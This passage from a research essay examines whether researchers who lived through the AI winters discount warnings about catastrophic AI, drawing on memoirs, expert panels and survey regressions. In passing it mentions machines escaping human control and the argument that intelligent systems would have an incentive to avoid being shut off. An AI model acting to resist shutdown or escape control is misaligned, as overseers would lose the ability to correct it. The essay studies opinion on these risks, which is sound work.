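**Melanie Mitchell** explicitly connects the winters to present claims. Mitchell's 2021 paper opens with failed forecasts of self-driving cars by 2020, then turns to McDermott's worst case, and Mitchell predicts that the cycle of springs and winters will probably continue. But the history is mostly background. Mitchell blames the cycle on how poorly people understand intelligence, and the argument consists of four fallacies that a reader can judge without having lived through a winter. One is the assumption that success at a narrow task is a first step toward general intelligence. Mitchell cites the engineer Stuart Dreyfus, Hubert's brother, who compared this to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress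 toward the moon. Another is the assumption that whatever people find hard, such as chess, must also be hard for a machine.

Mitchell also seems to have held this view before the bad job market. *Melanie Mitchell on AI hype* reproduces a passage, apparently from 1985, that calls the goals of AI "valid but long-range" and warns that the promises of people selling AI could make real progress look insignificant by comparison. If the date is right, Mitchell made this complaint as the boom approached its peak, about five years before being told to hide the name of the field.

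**Rodney Brooks** relies more on experience in his argument. He became a graduate student in AI in January 1976 and later directed MIT's AI laboratory. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) writes that his estimates of how fast technologies develop and spread draw on decades of watching AI and robotics professionally. In the previous year's scorecard, Brooks (2025) lists hype cycles that he "personally" lived through to argue against the claim that artificial general intelligence is close. He tells readers who object that this time is different, "I've got a Second Coming to sell you". This is a clear case of the third link, in which someone applies a lesson from past disappointments to human-level AI.

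The episodes that Brooks describes in detail, however, are confident claims that failed, not funding collapses. After the chess computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, people declared that it was "all over for humans". After IBM's Watson won the quiz show *Jeopardy* in 2011, doctors and health executives asked Brooks about the future of medicine. The most recent episode is Geoffrey Hinton's advice in 2016 to stop training radiologists, which a researcher who started a PhD in 2013 is old enough to remember. Lessons of this kind aren't limited to one generation, although older people have had time to learn more of them.

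Brooks also invokes the winters. In the Los Angeles Times' *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?* (2024), he tells readers to get their "thick coats" because another AI winter may be coming soon. New Savanna (2024) quotes him telling an MIT audience that large language models were following a "well worn hype cycle". He has extended the point from AI's promises to its dangers. In *The Seven Deadly Sins of Predicting the Future of AI* (2017), he complains of "hysteria" about how powerful AI will become and how quickly. An excerpt in Boing Boing's *Distinguished scientist on the mistakes pundits make when they predict the future* (2017) lists AI that might try to destroy us among the "fears of things that are not going to happen". Neither Mitchell's paper nor the 1984 panel extends the point to dangers, which requires a separate argument.

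Unusually, Brooks's memory can be checked against something he wrote during the bust. In March 1988, when he was 33 and expert systems had only recently started to fail, he published a column in the trade magazine *Manufacturing Engineering*. The column already has the tone of the later scorecards. Brooks wrote that the old-timers, "immunized" by the first round of neural networks in the early 1960s, seemed "less enamored than the new converts" of the new fashion for them. His remark states the generational explanation as he saw it at the time. But the immunity came from disappointment with one method, and Brooks was describing people older than himself. He was also quite hopeful. He described intelligence as a large collection of simpler processes that researchers would have to unlock one at a time, and he expected a constant flow of practical results along the way.

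**Richard Gabriel** lost more than either of them. He moved to Illinois because of the first winter, and the second hurt his Lisp company. He then took a degree in poetry, planning to return to research, but found in 1998 that "my research areas had been deleted by the Academy". If funding collapses produce distrust of advanced AI, Gabriel should distrust it strongly.

Gabriel instead draws a lesson about fashion in research. In his 2024 talk he calls the second winter "a disaster for computer science" because it nearly ended work on programming systems, which are live environments, such as Lisp machines, where a programmer can change a program while it is running. He has a similar worry about the present boom, because money for deep learning may leave symbolic AI short of funding, and on this view booms do as much harm as busts. Asked whether another winter is coming, he answers "Dunno".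 He rates the writing of language models at about high-school level but thinks the models are more sophisticated than many skeptics admit. He expects that AI will eventually produce "interesting individuals", though by other methods.

Gabriel also gives a different origin for his critical temperament. In his last year at school, a teacher wrote to Harvard suggesting that he had cheated, and Harvard turned him down. He says this made him "a cynical and caustic critic", and it happened in 1966 and 1967, years before he had heard of AI. One man's theory of his own character is weak evidence, and that applies equally to veterans who credit their temperament to the winters.

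People who went through the same crash could also disagree about what had gone wrong. According to Gabriel, the AI companies blamed Lisp for their failures. Anyone who agreed would have drawn a lesson about programming languages, which gave them no particular reason to distrust the next forecast.

### Memory at second hand

Most people now working in AI were not at the 1984 meeting and know about it, if at all, from reading. Eric Jang, a younger researcher, republished about twenty remarks from the transcript in *Selected Quotes from "The Dark Ages of AI Panel Discussion"* (2019) because they described "the feelings of many an AI researcher today". His selection leaves out McDermott's worst case and Schank's confession about the ten years. It keeps complaints about journalists, big companies with untrained AI groups, and conferences that had turned into trade shows. Jang seems to have read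 the transcript more as a description of a familiar kind of boom than as a warning about forecasts.

Recent writers have also returned to McDermott's 1976 paper. *AI Meets Natural Stupidity Revisited*, by Shwartz, applies its criticisms to current systems. Shwartz is a veteran who joined Schank's group at Yale after a PhD in 1979 and helped Schank start an AI company two years later. *Reflections on "Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity"* (2016) is by a student from outside the field who had previously heard mostly "confidence, excitement and urgency" about AI. Old texts can evidently teach some distrust of hype to people who never experienced a winter. This complicates the fourth link, which assumes that young researchers lack that distrust, though a few blog posts can't show how many have acquired it.

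The retellings also make the original warnings sound surer than they were. Mitchell's quotation from McDermott stops just before the sentence in which he calls the scenario unlikely. According to the encyclopedia article *AI winter*, Schank and Marvin Minsky, who had survived the 1970s winter, warned business at the 1984 meeting that disappointment would certainly follow. That account closely fits the generational explanation, since it has two veterans of one winter foreseeing the next. But the panel's transcript does not list Minsky among the speakers and mentions him only in an anecdote about a different event. It shows that the moderator was uneasy but thought a crash improbable, and that the panel couldn't agree.

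Brooks found that he had made the same kind of error. In the 1988 column, he claimed that a Stanford professor had predicted in 1962 that programming would be obsolete by 1963 because people would talk to neural networks in English. When he looked up the paper in 2025, he found that the professor, Bernard Widrow, had proposed connecting about 1,500 adjustable weights to a computer and teaching the machine "with the language of men". Brooks had inferred the part about conversing in English. "I plead guilty to overstating the things that I said he was overstating," he wrote, though he still considered Widrow's claims wildly overblown. Brooks started in AI fourteen years after Widrow's paper, so he had also inherited this story rather than witnessed it, and his version made the old hype look sillier than it was. Such errors matter when people use past forecasts to judge present ones.

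### Who is missing

Gabriel begins his talk by telling the audience to ask "how reliable the teller is". Mitchell was describing the job market three decades later, and Gabriel the 1970s five decades later. Somebody who now thinks the field is overexcited has good reason to recall failed promises that somebody who has become a believer may not think of at all. The panel transcript and the 1988 column therefore deserve more weight than anything the same people said later.

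This evidence is limited to people who left a written account. All the veterans quoted here made careers in the United States, although basic AI research suffered more in Britain in the 1970s. Veterans who saw no lesson in the winters had little reason to publish essays about them. The accounts also include hardly anyone who left AI for good, such as students who couldn't find a post or staff of failed companies. The closest example is Gabriel, who spent years in other work before returning to AI around 2013.

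The absence of researchers who left the field could distort the picture considerably. Suppose that a crash leaves 50 of 100 researchers distrustful of grand claims. If 30 of those 50 then quit the field, along with 10 of the others, 20 of the remaining 60 would be distrustful. A survey of those who stayed would suggest that the crash had made a third of researchers distrustful, when it had made half of them so. Such a survey could equally overstate the crash's effect, if the people who had believed the promises most firmly left in disgust and their more cautious colleagues stayed.

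## Why would distrust of promises become distrust of warnings?

AI disappointed people in the 1970s and 1980s because it delivered less than its proponents had promised. Someone who warns that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe isn't promising anything, and may even want the field to get less money. A researcher could come out of the winters distrusting every sales pitch and still take such warnings seriously, as Russell does. Skeptics who distrust both promises and warnings need a reason to connect them, and they give three: the warnings assume the same capabilities as the promises, the warnings work as advertising, and the warnings may cause a backlash that costs the field its funding. Only the first is a reason to think the warnings are false.

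### Shared premises, advertising and backlash

Superhuman machines can escape human control only if somebody builds them. The chance of this kind of catastrophe by a given date is therefore the chance that HLMI arrives by then, multiplied by the chance that it causes a catastrophe by then if it does arrive. Suppose a researcher thinks HLMI has a 50% chance of arriving by 2050 and, if it does, a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by then. The risk is 5%. If memories of failed forecasts lead the researcher to lower the chance of arrival to 10%, the risk falls to 1%, even if the researcher hasn't reconsidered how a superhuman machine would behave.

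This inference is legitimate but limited. It doesn't change the second number, and it may mean only that the danger comes later, since HLMI that doesn't arrive by 2050 could arrive in 2080. It also doesn't apply to dangers that don't require HLMI. In *Rise of Concerns About AI*, Dietterich and Horvitz (2015) imagined an autonomous system with access to large weapons or major financial markets, and observed that it "would not need to be particularly intelligent to pose risks".

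A company that warns its product might end the world is also telling customers that the product is extraordinarily powerful, so the warning can look like advertising. Researchers who study the danger can gain as well. The essay *Fear humans not artificial intelligence* describes their talk of an "existential threat" as partly "a call to be funded generously". Veterans who remember how founders talked to investors in 1984 may find this easy to believe. But having a motive to say something doesn't make it false. If a company would issue the same warning whether or not the danger was real, the warning isn't evidence either way, and a listener should rely on the other evidence rather than think the danger less likely because the warning was self-serving. The suspicion also doesn't apply to people who gain nothing by warning.

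Fear of a backlash has even less to do with whether a warning is true. The think tank ITIF (2016) listed five "myths" about AI that it said could undermine the field's progress "if left unchecked". A true warning can frighten the public and legislators at least as much as a false one, so someone who fears a backlash has a reason to want warnings kept quiet whether or not they are true. The winters are also a poor precedent for such a backlash, because they followed disappointment, budget pressure and American politics, and had little to do with public fear of AI. Recent experience doesn't support the worry either. The Decoder (2026) reports American AI investment of $285.9 billion in a year when public trust continued to erode. University researchers who depend on government grants may still have more to fear from public opinion than companies do.

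### Waldrop's advice in 1984

During a discussion of hype at the 1984 panel on the "dark ages" of AI, Mitch Waldrop, a journalist at *Science*, made a case for taking fears seriously. He had just come from the writer Isaac Asimov's annual seminar, where people from many walks of life tried to draft a "human impact statement" for AI. McDermott and colleagues record that Waldrop found plenty of exaggerated expectations there but was struck more by the "flip side", exaggerated fears. People worried that computers would destroy their privacy and freedom, that machines would take their jobs, and that rigid automated systems would turn them into cogs. Waldrop called the worry about jobs the "Frankenstein Anxiety".

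He dismissed the expectations but not the fears, which he told the audience were "not groundless". He said there was no point in calling them neurotic and that the field should "get out in front of this Frankenstein issue". If people expect physicists to be concerned about arms control and chemists about toxic waste, he argued, they can reasonably expect AI researchers to be concerned about what AI does to people. He asked for sober thought about the problems and didn't want anyone "crying 'chicken little'".

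So distrust of promises did not have to become distrust of warnings, even at a meeting preoccupied with hype. But Waldrop was a reporter, with no AI grants to lose. His examples were also easier to accept than today's warnings about extinction. Job losses, government databases and a program that listens to telephone calls don't require HLMI, and none of his examples involved a machine escaping human control. Roger Schank, who spoke next, said that what the general public believed was not an issue. He worried that funding would collapse because big companies would spend millions on AI, get little for it and complain to the Secretary of Defense.

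### Two panels of senior researchers

Senior researchers later treated promises and warnings as two forms of the same mistake. In 2008 Eric Horvitz, then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), set up a panel on the long-term future of AI, which AAAI asked to address the "myths and potential realities" of people's anxieties. *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (Horvitz and Selman, 2009), an interim report by the panel's two chairs, described a popular belief that AI research would lead to "utopia or catastrophe". At one end it put Ray Kurzweil's hopes for a technological singularity, a point at which AI overtakes human intelligence, and at the other, stories of robots out of control. It called both "radical".

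The panel doubted both that there would be an intelligence explosion, in which computers design ever more intelligent computers, and that people would lose control of intelligent systems on a large scale. Members suggested telling the public about "the low likelihood of the radical outcomes". The interim report doesn't explain why the likelihood is low, and it doesn't mention the winters. The chairs do write in it that AI scientists "openly refer to progress as being somewhat disappointing in its pace", in contrast to genetic engineering in 1975, when biologists met urgently because their field was moving so fast. This suggests that the panel was unworried at least partly because the machines of 2009 could do so little. Members still wanted more research on verifying the behavior of complex systems, and some wanted technical work on the intelligence explosion itself.

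Selman gave a franker account about five years later in a set of slides, *Intelligence Explosion*. He recalled that the warnings "came from outside AI" and seemed too alarmist and perhaps "over-hyped". This is unusually direct evidence that senior researchers judged warnings by the standard they applied to promises. But Selman also said that sentiment had changed among "a good fraction of AI researchers" since the panel, mainly because machines were finally starting to see and hear. A lasting distrust acquired in the 1980s should not have faded in five years because of better machine perception. Selman gave no figures, though, and those who changed their minds may have been the least distrustful to begin with.

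The second statement came from the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence, a series of studies that Horvitz had started and funded at Stanford. In its report *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030* (2016), a panel of seventeen "found no cause for concern that AI is an imminent threat to humankind". The panel mainly cited AI's limited capabilities. Nobody had built machines with long-term goals of their own, nobody was likely to do so soon, and each existing application had taken years of specialized work. These reasons support the claim that no threat was imminent, but they give much less support to the panel's stronger claim, which surprised Russell, that superhuman robots were probably not even possible.

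The panel then turned from whether the fears were true to the effects they might have. It wrote that if society met AI mainly with "fear and suspicion", the resulting missteps would slow the technology or drive it underground and hold back work on safety. Elsewhere it warned that "scare-mongering" could fuel opposition to technologies that might benefit everyone. If the panel was right, public alarm could make AI more dangerous. But alarm could have that effect even if the danger was real, so the effect is not evidence that the warnings are false.

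The two statements are not independent. Five of the seventeen panelists in 2016, including the chair, Peter Stone, appear on the list of 2008–09 panel members in AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures*, as do four of the seven people on the committee that set the 2016 panel's task. Neither statement can show a difference between generations. The 2008–09 panel included both David Waltz, who left MIT for Illinois during the first winter, and Andrew Ng, who was a child during the expert systems boom.

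A more serious difficulty is that neither panel was opposed to hype in general. Horvitz and Selman reported "deep enthusiasm and optimism" about what AI would do for the world. The 2016 panel, which included Rodney Brooks, predicted that self-driving transport would "soon be commonplace" and expected traffic jams to become obsolete. People who distrusted all sweeping claims would have hesitated over those sentences. The panels accepted large claims about benefits but rejected those about dangers and the singularity. A desire to protect the field's reputation explains that pattern at least as well as a lesson from the winters does.

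By November 2026 the views in the series had changed, and its third report suggests that people can doubt the business of AI without feeling reassured about the technology. Constantin (2026), in *Stanford AI100 report*, writes that the third report describes scaling as hitting limits and AI as "not yet paying its way", which a winter veteran might say about an expert systems company. But a notice in Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* (2026) summarizes the same report as finding that the technology has "outrun both expectations and governance".

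### Two winter-era researchers

Thomas Dietterich finished a PhD in 1984, sat on the 2008–09 panel and later served as AAAI president. AI Impacts invited about 20,000 researchers, including Dietterich, to take its 2023 expert survey, which included questions about human extinction. He declined after reading the questions. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he complained that many of them took an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". For some, respondents had to assume that HLMI would eventually exist, which not every researcher believes. He thought almost any answer to such questions could support an alarming conclusion.

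His objection is the shared-premise argument applied to a questionnaire. But a conditional question separates doubts about danger from doubts about timing well, because even someone who thinks HLMI will never arrive can say what it would probably do. Readers who forget the condition will overstate the risk. If a respondent gives HLMI an even chance of arriving and says it would then have a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the overall risk is 5%, and quoting the 10% without the condition doubles it.

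Katja Grace, who led the survey, replied that it is important to know whether most researchers consider existential risk a concern, and that the question deserves at least one survey. Refusals like Dietterich's make the results harder to interpret, because the survey will undercount skeptics if people who reject its premise decline to take it. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part and regretted it. He called the survey's scenarios "vague, hyped-up notions" that serve as a "smokescreen" for more urgent problems. He was applying the language of hype to a warning, but his complaint was that the scenarios distract people, which they could do even if they are possible.

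Dietterich was skeptical about timelines but only mildly skeptical about the risks, and he didn't mention the winters. In their 2015 essay, he and Horvitz wrote that the field had made "surprisingly little progress" toward general intelligence. They also thought an intelligence explosion would conflict with known limits on how efficiently algorithms can learn and reason. But they urged computer scientists to keep investigating how people might lose control of machines, even if the danger seemed slight and distant.

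Alan Bundy comes much closer to what the generational explanation predicts, because he cites past disappointments as a reason to set aside a warning about catastrophe. He joined the University of Edinburgh in 1971, two years before Lighthill's report. In *Smart Machines Are Not a Threat to Humanity* (Bundy, 2017), he grants that machines could in principle match human intelligence, but says he has "lived through too many AI hype cycles" to expect the latest to succeed where earlier ones failed. He concludes that this is not the time to worry about smart machines.

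Most of the essay makes a different argument, though. Bundy thinks people who fear superintelligence treat intelligence as a single scale, like IQ, that machines are climbing. He thinks there are many kinds of intelligence, and that AI systems excel at one thing and fail at everything else. The chess computer Deep Blue, for example, couldn't move its own pieces. Whether this argument is right doesn't depend on Bundy's experience, so someone who entered the field last year could assess it too.

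Bundy's distrust of promises also led him to give a warning. In 1983 President Reagan proposed the Strategic Defense Initiative, in which satellites would detect Soviet missiles and lasers would destroy them within seconds, leaving no time for a human decision. Bundy and other computer scientists argued that the system would most likely mistake something harmless for an attack and start the nuclear war it was meant to prevent. Earlier warning systems had reacted to a moonrise and a flock of geese, but people had intervened in time.

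Doubting a machine's builders therefore makes the danger seem smaller if the machine is dangerous only when it works brilliantly, but larger if it is dangerous when it fails. Warnings about HLMI involve both, because they assume that developers will succeed in making a powerful machine and fail to make it safe. An assurance that people will be able to control such a machine is also a promise about technology, so somebody who learned from the winters to distrust AI researchers' promises should, to be consistent, distrust that one too. In the earlier example, lowering the chance of HLMI by 2050 to 10% but raising the chance that it would cause a catastrophe to 30% would give a risk of 3%, compared with 1% from doubting the capability alone.

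### The University College London survey

Essays by a few prominent people can't show how often researchers distrust both promises and warnings. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence from a much larger group. The University College London team emailed 99,516 randomly selected people who had published papers on AI and related subjects from January 2020 to February 2024. In June and July 2024, 7,595 of them started the survey and 5,318 finished it, and the team analyzed 4,260 responses. About three-quarters of the respondents worked in universities or research organizations. About 87% thought AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks, and 9% thought the risks were greater.

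The survey asked an open-ended question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" The team sorted 3,718 answers into categories, up to three per answer. Malicious use came first at 10.6%, then misuse at 9.9%, misinformation at 8.8% and jobs at 7.1%. Hype was the main worry of 5.1% (about 190 people), and existential risk of 3.4% (about 126). Karanam, who did most of the sorting, writes in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that the result is a "corrective to the media hype" about existential risk, but acknowledges that the categories involved subjective judgment.

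This correction is weaker than it looks, because the question asked for one worry, not a probability. A researcher who sees a one-in-ten chance of extinction could still name misinformation, which is already here. Alignment and control (4.0%), advanced AI (2.0%) and disempowerment (1.0%) were also counted separately from existential risk. Together the four categories would total 10.4%, about level with malicious use, or less if some answers fell into more than one of them.

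The survey also asked whether artificial general intelligence (AGI) is inevitable, without defining it. Of the respondents, 51% agreed, 24% disagreed and 25% chose neither. Hype was the main worry of 10% of those who did not think AGI inevitable and 2% of those who did. Existential risk or alignment was the main worry of 1% and 5%, respectively. People who thought AGI inevitable were also more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible. These results fit the shared-premise argument, since people who accept the premise have more to hope for and more to fear, while people who reject it see exaggeration. One respondent in the hype category complained about both hype and alarm, saying that people "overhype it or else see it as an evil in and of itself".

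These differences are weak evidence about causes. Distrust of hype may lead people to doubt AGI, or people who doubt AGI for technical reasons may then see talk about it as hype. The paper doesn't explain whether it counts the 25% who chose neither as non-believers. Even among believers, about 95% named something other than existential risk or alignment, so doubt about AGI can't be the main reason so few researchers put these first.

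The comparison between employers also shows no obvious effect of the winters. Among researchers at companies, 7% named hype, compared with 4% at universities. The survey also dates from 2024, so its figures may no longer describe the field. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a newer survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favored slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems. The two surveys asked different questions, so comparing them can't show whether opinion has changed.

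The main gap in the survey's evidence for the generational explanation is age. O'Donovan and colleagues compared worries by gender, employer, belief in AGI, optimism about AI and attitude toward the public, but they report no breakdown by age or years in the field. None of the thirteen findings in the summary of the team's fuller report, *Visions, values, voices* (UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation, 2025), concerns age either. The survey shows that worry about hype and lack of worry about existential risk tend to go together, but not where either comes from. A professor who lost a grant in 1988 and a student tired of press releases in 2024 could both have answered "hype", and readers could not tell them apart from the published results.

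## Do older or more senior researchers answer surveys differently?

Several other surveys recorded respondents' ages or years in the field, and they show little difference between senior and junior researchers. The two available regressions on when HLMI will arrive point in opposite directions, and either result could be due to chance. An informal analysis found early-career researchers more worried about danger, but a later and much larger survey found that seniority had little effect on this worry. This is decent evidence against a large gap between career stages in machine learning. It is weaker evidence about the winters, because winter-era researchers make up a small part of every sample.

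### Early polls

Muehlhauser reports that Donald Michie polled 67 computer scientists in 1972, and 42% expected computers to take more than 50 years to reach adult human intelligence. The poll provides a baseline from before the Lighthill report. A reprint of the results lists "percentages" that add up to only 62. These are probably head counts, with five of the 67 people missing. If so, reading them as percentages would understate every group's share by more than a third.

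In 2006, at a conference marking fifty years since the Dartmouth workshop that launched AI as a field, audience members voted on when machines would simulate every aspect of human intelligence. Of the 123 who answered, 41% said more than 50 years and another 41% said never. The combined 82% is nearly double the share who chose more than 50 years in Michie's 1972 survey, as one would expect if two funding collapses had made the whole field more cautious. But simulating "every aspect" is a stricter test than Michie's, and the two surveys polled different kinds of people. The 2006 audience included both founders of the field and graduate students, and the totals don't separate them. Still, so many people chose the two most distant options that the students must have shared the founders' doubts, unless very few students were present.

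Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom came closer to comparing generations in 2012 and 2013, when they put the same questions to several groups. These included the hundred most-cited authors in AI, who were older than average, and people attending conferences on artificial general intelligence. The most-cited authors gave a median date of 2050 for a 50% chance of HLMI, and the conference-goers gave 2040. The most-cited authors also put the chance of an existential catastrophe at 8%, compared with 24% for the conference-goers.

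The older group doubted both the timing and the danger, as the generational explanation predicts. But people go to conferences on artificial general intelligence because they already think it is worth working on, so young researchers who thought the idea was nonsense would not have been in the younger group. Also, only 29 of the hundred most-cited authors replied.

Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI, polled fellows of AAAI in 2016. The association elects fellows for sustained contributions, so most have long careers. Of the 80 who answered, 67.5% thought superintelligence was more than 25 years away and 25% thought it would never come. Etzioni concluded that experts do not consider superintelligent AI a threat to humanity. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell objected in a published reply that he had asked when superintelligence would arrive, not whether it would be dangerous,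 so the poll could not support his conclusion.

The fellows' answers may not show unusual doubt about timing. In a different team's survey that same year, machine-learning researchers, most of them early in their careers, gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving within 45 years. Many of them would presumably also have chosen "more than 25 years" if Etzioni had asked them, especially as superintelligence is a higher bar than HLMI. The quarter of fellows who said "never" are more distinctive, but no younger group answered the same question, so there is nothing to compare them with.

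### Seniority and timelines in 2016

Grace, Salvatier and colleagues asked junior and senior researchers the same questions for *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). They contacted 1,634 researchers who had published at either of two leading machine-learning conferences in 2015, and 352 responded in May and June 2016. The survey defined high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) as unaided machines doing every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

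The team then used a regression to estimate how answers differed with seniority, citations, gender, the region of the respondent's first degree, and the wording of the question, holding the other factors constant in each case. The team measured seniority as years since starting a PhD, which it looked up in public profiles.

Seniority had a coefficient of 0.097 (standard error 0.131) in a model of the natural logarithm of the number of years until the respondent thought HLMI as likely as not. Since *e*^0.097 ≈ 1.10, a researcher one standard deviation more senior than another expected to wait about 10% longer, for example 44 years instead of 40. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.16 to 0.35, which means a wait between 15% shorter and 42% longer. The data are therefore compatible with senior researchers being more doubtful, less doubtful or no different.

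The region of a respondent's first degree mattered much more. Respondents with North American degrees expected to wait nearly three times as long as those with Asian degrees (the coefficient was 1.05, and *e*^1.05 ≈ 2.9). Grace and colleagues concluded that seniority was "not predictive" of timelines.

This conclusion is fair for ordinary differences in career length but less secure for the much larger gap between generations. The team's comparison of respondents with non-respondents suggests that one standard deviation in seniority is about nine years. Someone who started a PhD in 1986 was therefore about three standard deviations, or 27 years, senior to someone who started in 2013. If the effect grows steadily with seniority, the best estimate is that the older researcher would expect to wait about a third longer, but the interval runs from 38% shorter to almost three times as long. The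 2016 data therefore provide no positive evidence of a generational difference as large as the regional one, but they can't rule it out.

Citations complicate the comparison further, because researchers collect them as they age. More-cited researchers had slightly shorter timelines (a coefficient of −0.103, with a standard error of 0.133). The regression holds citations constant, so the seniority coefficient compares an older researcher with an equally cited younger one. That is an odd way to test claims about eminent veterans, who tend to be both senior and highly cited. Taken at face value, the two coefficients would roughly cancel out for them. Both are too uncertain for firm conclusions, but they don't support the impression from Müller and Bostrom's groups that highly cited researchers expect HLMI later.

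### The opposite sign in 2019

*Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) repeated the survey, mostly in September and October 2019, with researchers who had published at the 2018 meetings of the same two conferences. Its definition of human-level machine intelligence was somewhat easier to meet, requiring machines collectively to do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. This time older researchers, with age approximated by years since a first degree, expected such machines slightly sooner (coefficient −0.089, standard error 0.077, 289 respondents).

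If the age coefficient is per standard deviation, as it almost certainly is, a researcher one standard deviation older expected to wait about 9% less for the machines, with an interval from 21% less to 6% more. In a fuller model that also included citations and question wording, the estimate shrank to 7% less. The units have to be inferred because the paper describes the outcome as the logarithm of the "year" and doesn't state the scale of the age variable. The outcome must be years of waiting, as in 2016, because the regression's baseline value of 4.2 corresponds to about 67 years, while the logarithm of a calendar year such as 2060 would be 7.6. The age coefficient can't plausibly be per year of age, since a researcher 30 years older would then expect the machines 14 times sooner. With ages spread over decades, a per-year coefficient would also have a standard error far smaller than 0.077.

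Combining the two surveys' estimates, weighted by precision, gives a wait about 4% shorter per standard deviation of seniority, with an interval from 16% shorter to 9% longer. Over the three standard deviations between a researcher who started in 1986 and one who started in 2013, the interval becomes 40% shorter to about 30% longer. This calculation is rough, since the surveys measured career length differently and 27 years may not be three standard deviations in the second sample. But it makes a large generational gap in timelines look unlikely, which the 2016 figures alone did not. It also assumes that the effect builds up gradually, so a jump confined to people who lived through the late 1980s would barely show up.

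Region mattered again in 2019, though less clearly. Researchers with Asian first degrees expected to wait about 38% less than those with North American degrees. The paper gives 49%, apparently a logarithm misread as a percentage. Zhang and colleagues warn that none of their significant predictors would remain significant after correcting for the number of variables tested.

The regional difference is weak evidence for the generational explanation. North America and Europe had the best-known funding collapses, while AI funding in South Korea, for example, grew through the late 1980s, so students in North America may have absorbed a caution that students in Asia did not. Most respondents were too young to have experienced a collapse, so they would have to have inherited this distrust. But the European responses fit this idea poorly. Basic AI research suffered most in Britain in the 1970s, yet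 in 2016 respondents with European degrees expected to wait only about 1.7 times as long as those with Asian degrees, well short of the North American figure. This comparison is loose because Britain is only part of Europe. Education in Asia and North America also differs in many other ways, so there is no particular reason to attribute the gap to the winters.

### What the averages can hide

Standard methods misrepresent the views of people who think HLMI will never arrive. Both teams fitted each respondent's answers with a curve that eventually reaches 100%, though Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that some respondents may believe there is a chance HLMI will never happen. The curve gives a researcher who would have answered "never" in Etzioni's poll a very long but finite timeline. If older researchers say "never" more often than younger ones, these surveys will understate how much the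 two groups differ.

More established researchers also seem less likely to respond to surveys. In 2016, respondents had been in the field for an average of 8.6 years and non-respondents for 11.1, a statistically significant difference. In 2019, non-respondents had higher scores on the h-index, which measures how much a researcher publishes and how often others cite the work. The oldest group is small, so a few refusals like Dietterich's could change its results considerably. But busy senior researchers decline surveys for many reasons, and nobody has shown that those who decline are more skeptical than those who answer.

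A forecast date for HLMI may also not measure anything as stable as hype aversion. In the 2019 survey, half the respondents estimated the chance of HLMI by a given year, and the other half estimated the year by which HLMI would have a given chance of arriving. The two questions are logically equivalent, but people asked for years predicted waits about 43% shorter. That gap is far larger than the difference associated with one standard deviation of seniority in either survey.

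Zhang and colleagues also asked about nearer milestones, such as folding laundry, writing a bestseller and finding software vulnerabilities. Researchers who gave late dates for HLMI did not reliably give late dates for these milestones, as they should have if they generally distrusted optimistic forecasts. The finding doesn't rule out a narrower hype aversion, because someone who distrusts only sweeping claims could consistently expect a laundry-folding robot soon and HLMI never. But it suggests that an HLMI date alone is a poor test for hype aversion.

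### Seniority and danger

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest survey relevant to doubts about danger, the one Dietterich declined. In October 2023, 2,778 researchers responded. They had to assume that HLMI would eventually exist and divide 100% among five long-run outcomes for humanity. The median probability for the worst category, "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)", was 5%, and the mean was 9%. According to the paper, seniority "had little effect" on this answer.

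This is the most direct published result on age and risk skepticism, and it goes against the generational explanation. The conditional wording makes it stronger evidence. If veterans habitually distrusted warnings about AI, their answers should have shown it.

Grace and colleagues also added four venues to the two machine-learning conferences, including the AAAI conference, where the 1984 panel on the "dark ages" had met. Long-established AI conferences like this one seem more likely to include people who began with the older, symbolic methods. Respondents from the added venues had similar opinions to the rest.

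A smaller survey from the year before seems to point the other way. *Analysis of AI Safety surveys for field-building insights* reanalyzed the public data from the June to August 2022 wave, which had 738 respondents, and found that researchers with five years of experience or less thought the risks of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) were greater than more experienced researchers did. The post also cites Marius Hobbhahn, a PhD student who talked to more than 100 academics about AI safety and found the less experienced ones more sympathetic.

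There are two reasons to doubt that the winters explain this difference. First, the dividing line is too recent. Someone with six years of experience in 2022 would have counted as seasoned, despite having started in 2016, well into the deep learning boom. The comparison is therefore mostly between people who began during the boom and people who began slightly later in it. Second, a similar split would appear if newcomers were more open to new topics, or if people became less worried about AI as they grew used to working on it.

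The other reason is that only 149 people in the 2022 wave answered the general question about AI causing human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. If half of them had been junior, the gap between junior and senior respondents would have needed to be about 16 percentage points to be distinguishable from chance. The post presents its results as graphs with error bars and describes them as meant to give "directional understanding". The later survey, which found little effect, deserves more weight.

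In February and March 2022, Vael Gates interviewed 97 AI researchers for 40 to 60 minutes each. Gates asked what they thought of two arguments: that highly intelligent systems will fail to pursue exactly what their designers intended, and that such systems will have an incentive to avoid being shut off. According to Gates in *Predicting research interest in AI alignment*, age did not "particularly seem to affect" either timelines or sympathy for the arguments. If anything, the people who thought the arguments invalid were a couple of years younger than those who accepted them.

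More senior interviewees were also more likely to have heard of AI safety and alignment, and people who had heard of them were somewhat more sympathetic to the arguments. This could partly offset any skepticism that comes with age. However, Gates calls the analysis messy and did not correct for the many comparisons. The oldest interviewee was about 56, so the interviews provide little evidence about people who lost jobs or grants in the 1980s.

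One interview finding does support part of the generational explanation. Thinking that human-level AI will happen seemed to be "approximately a prerequisite" for being concerned about its risks, so doubt about timing does seem to reduce concern, as the shared-premise argument implies. However, there is no sign that older people have more of this doubt.

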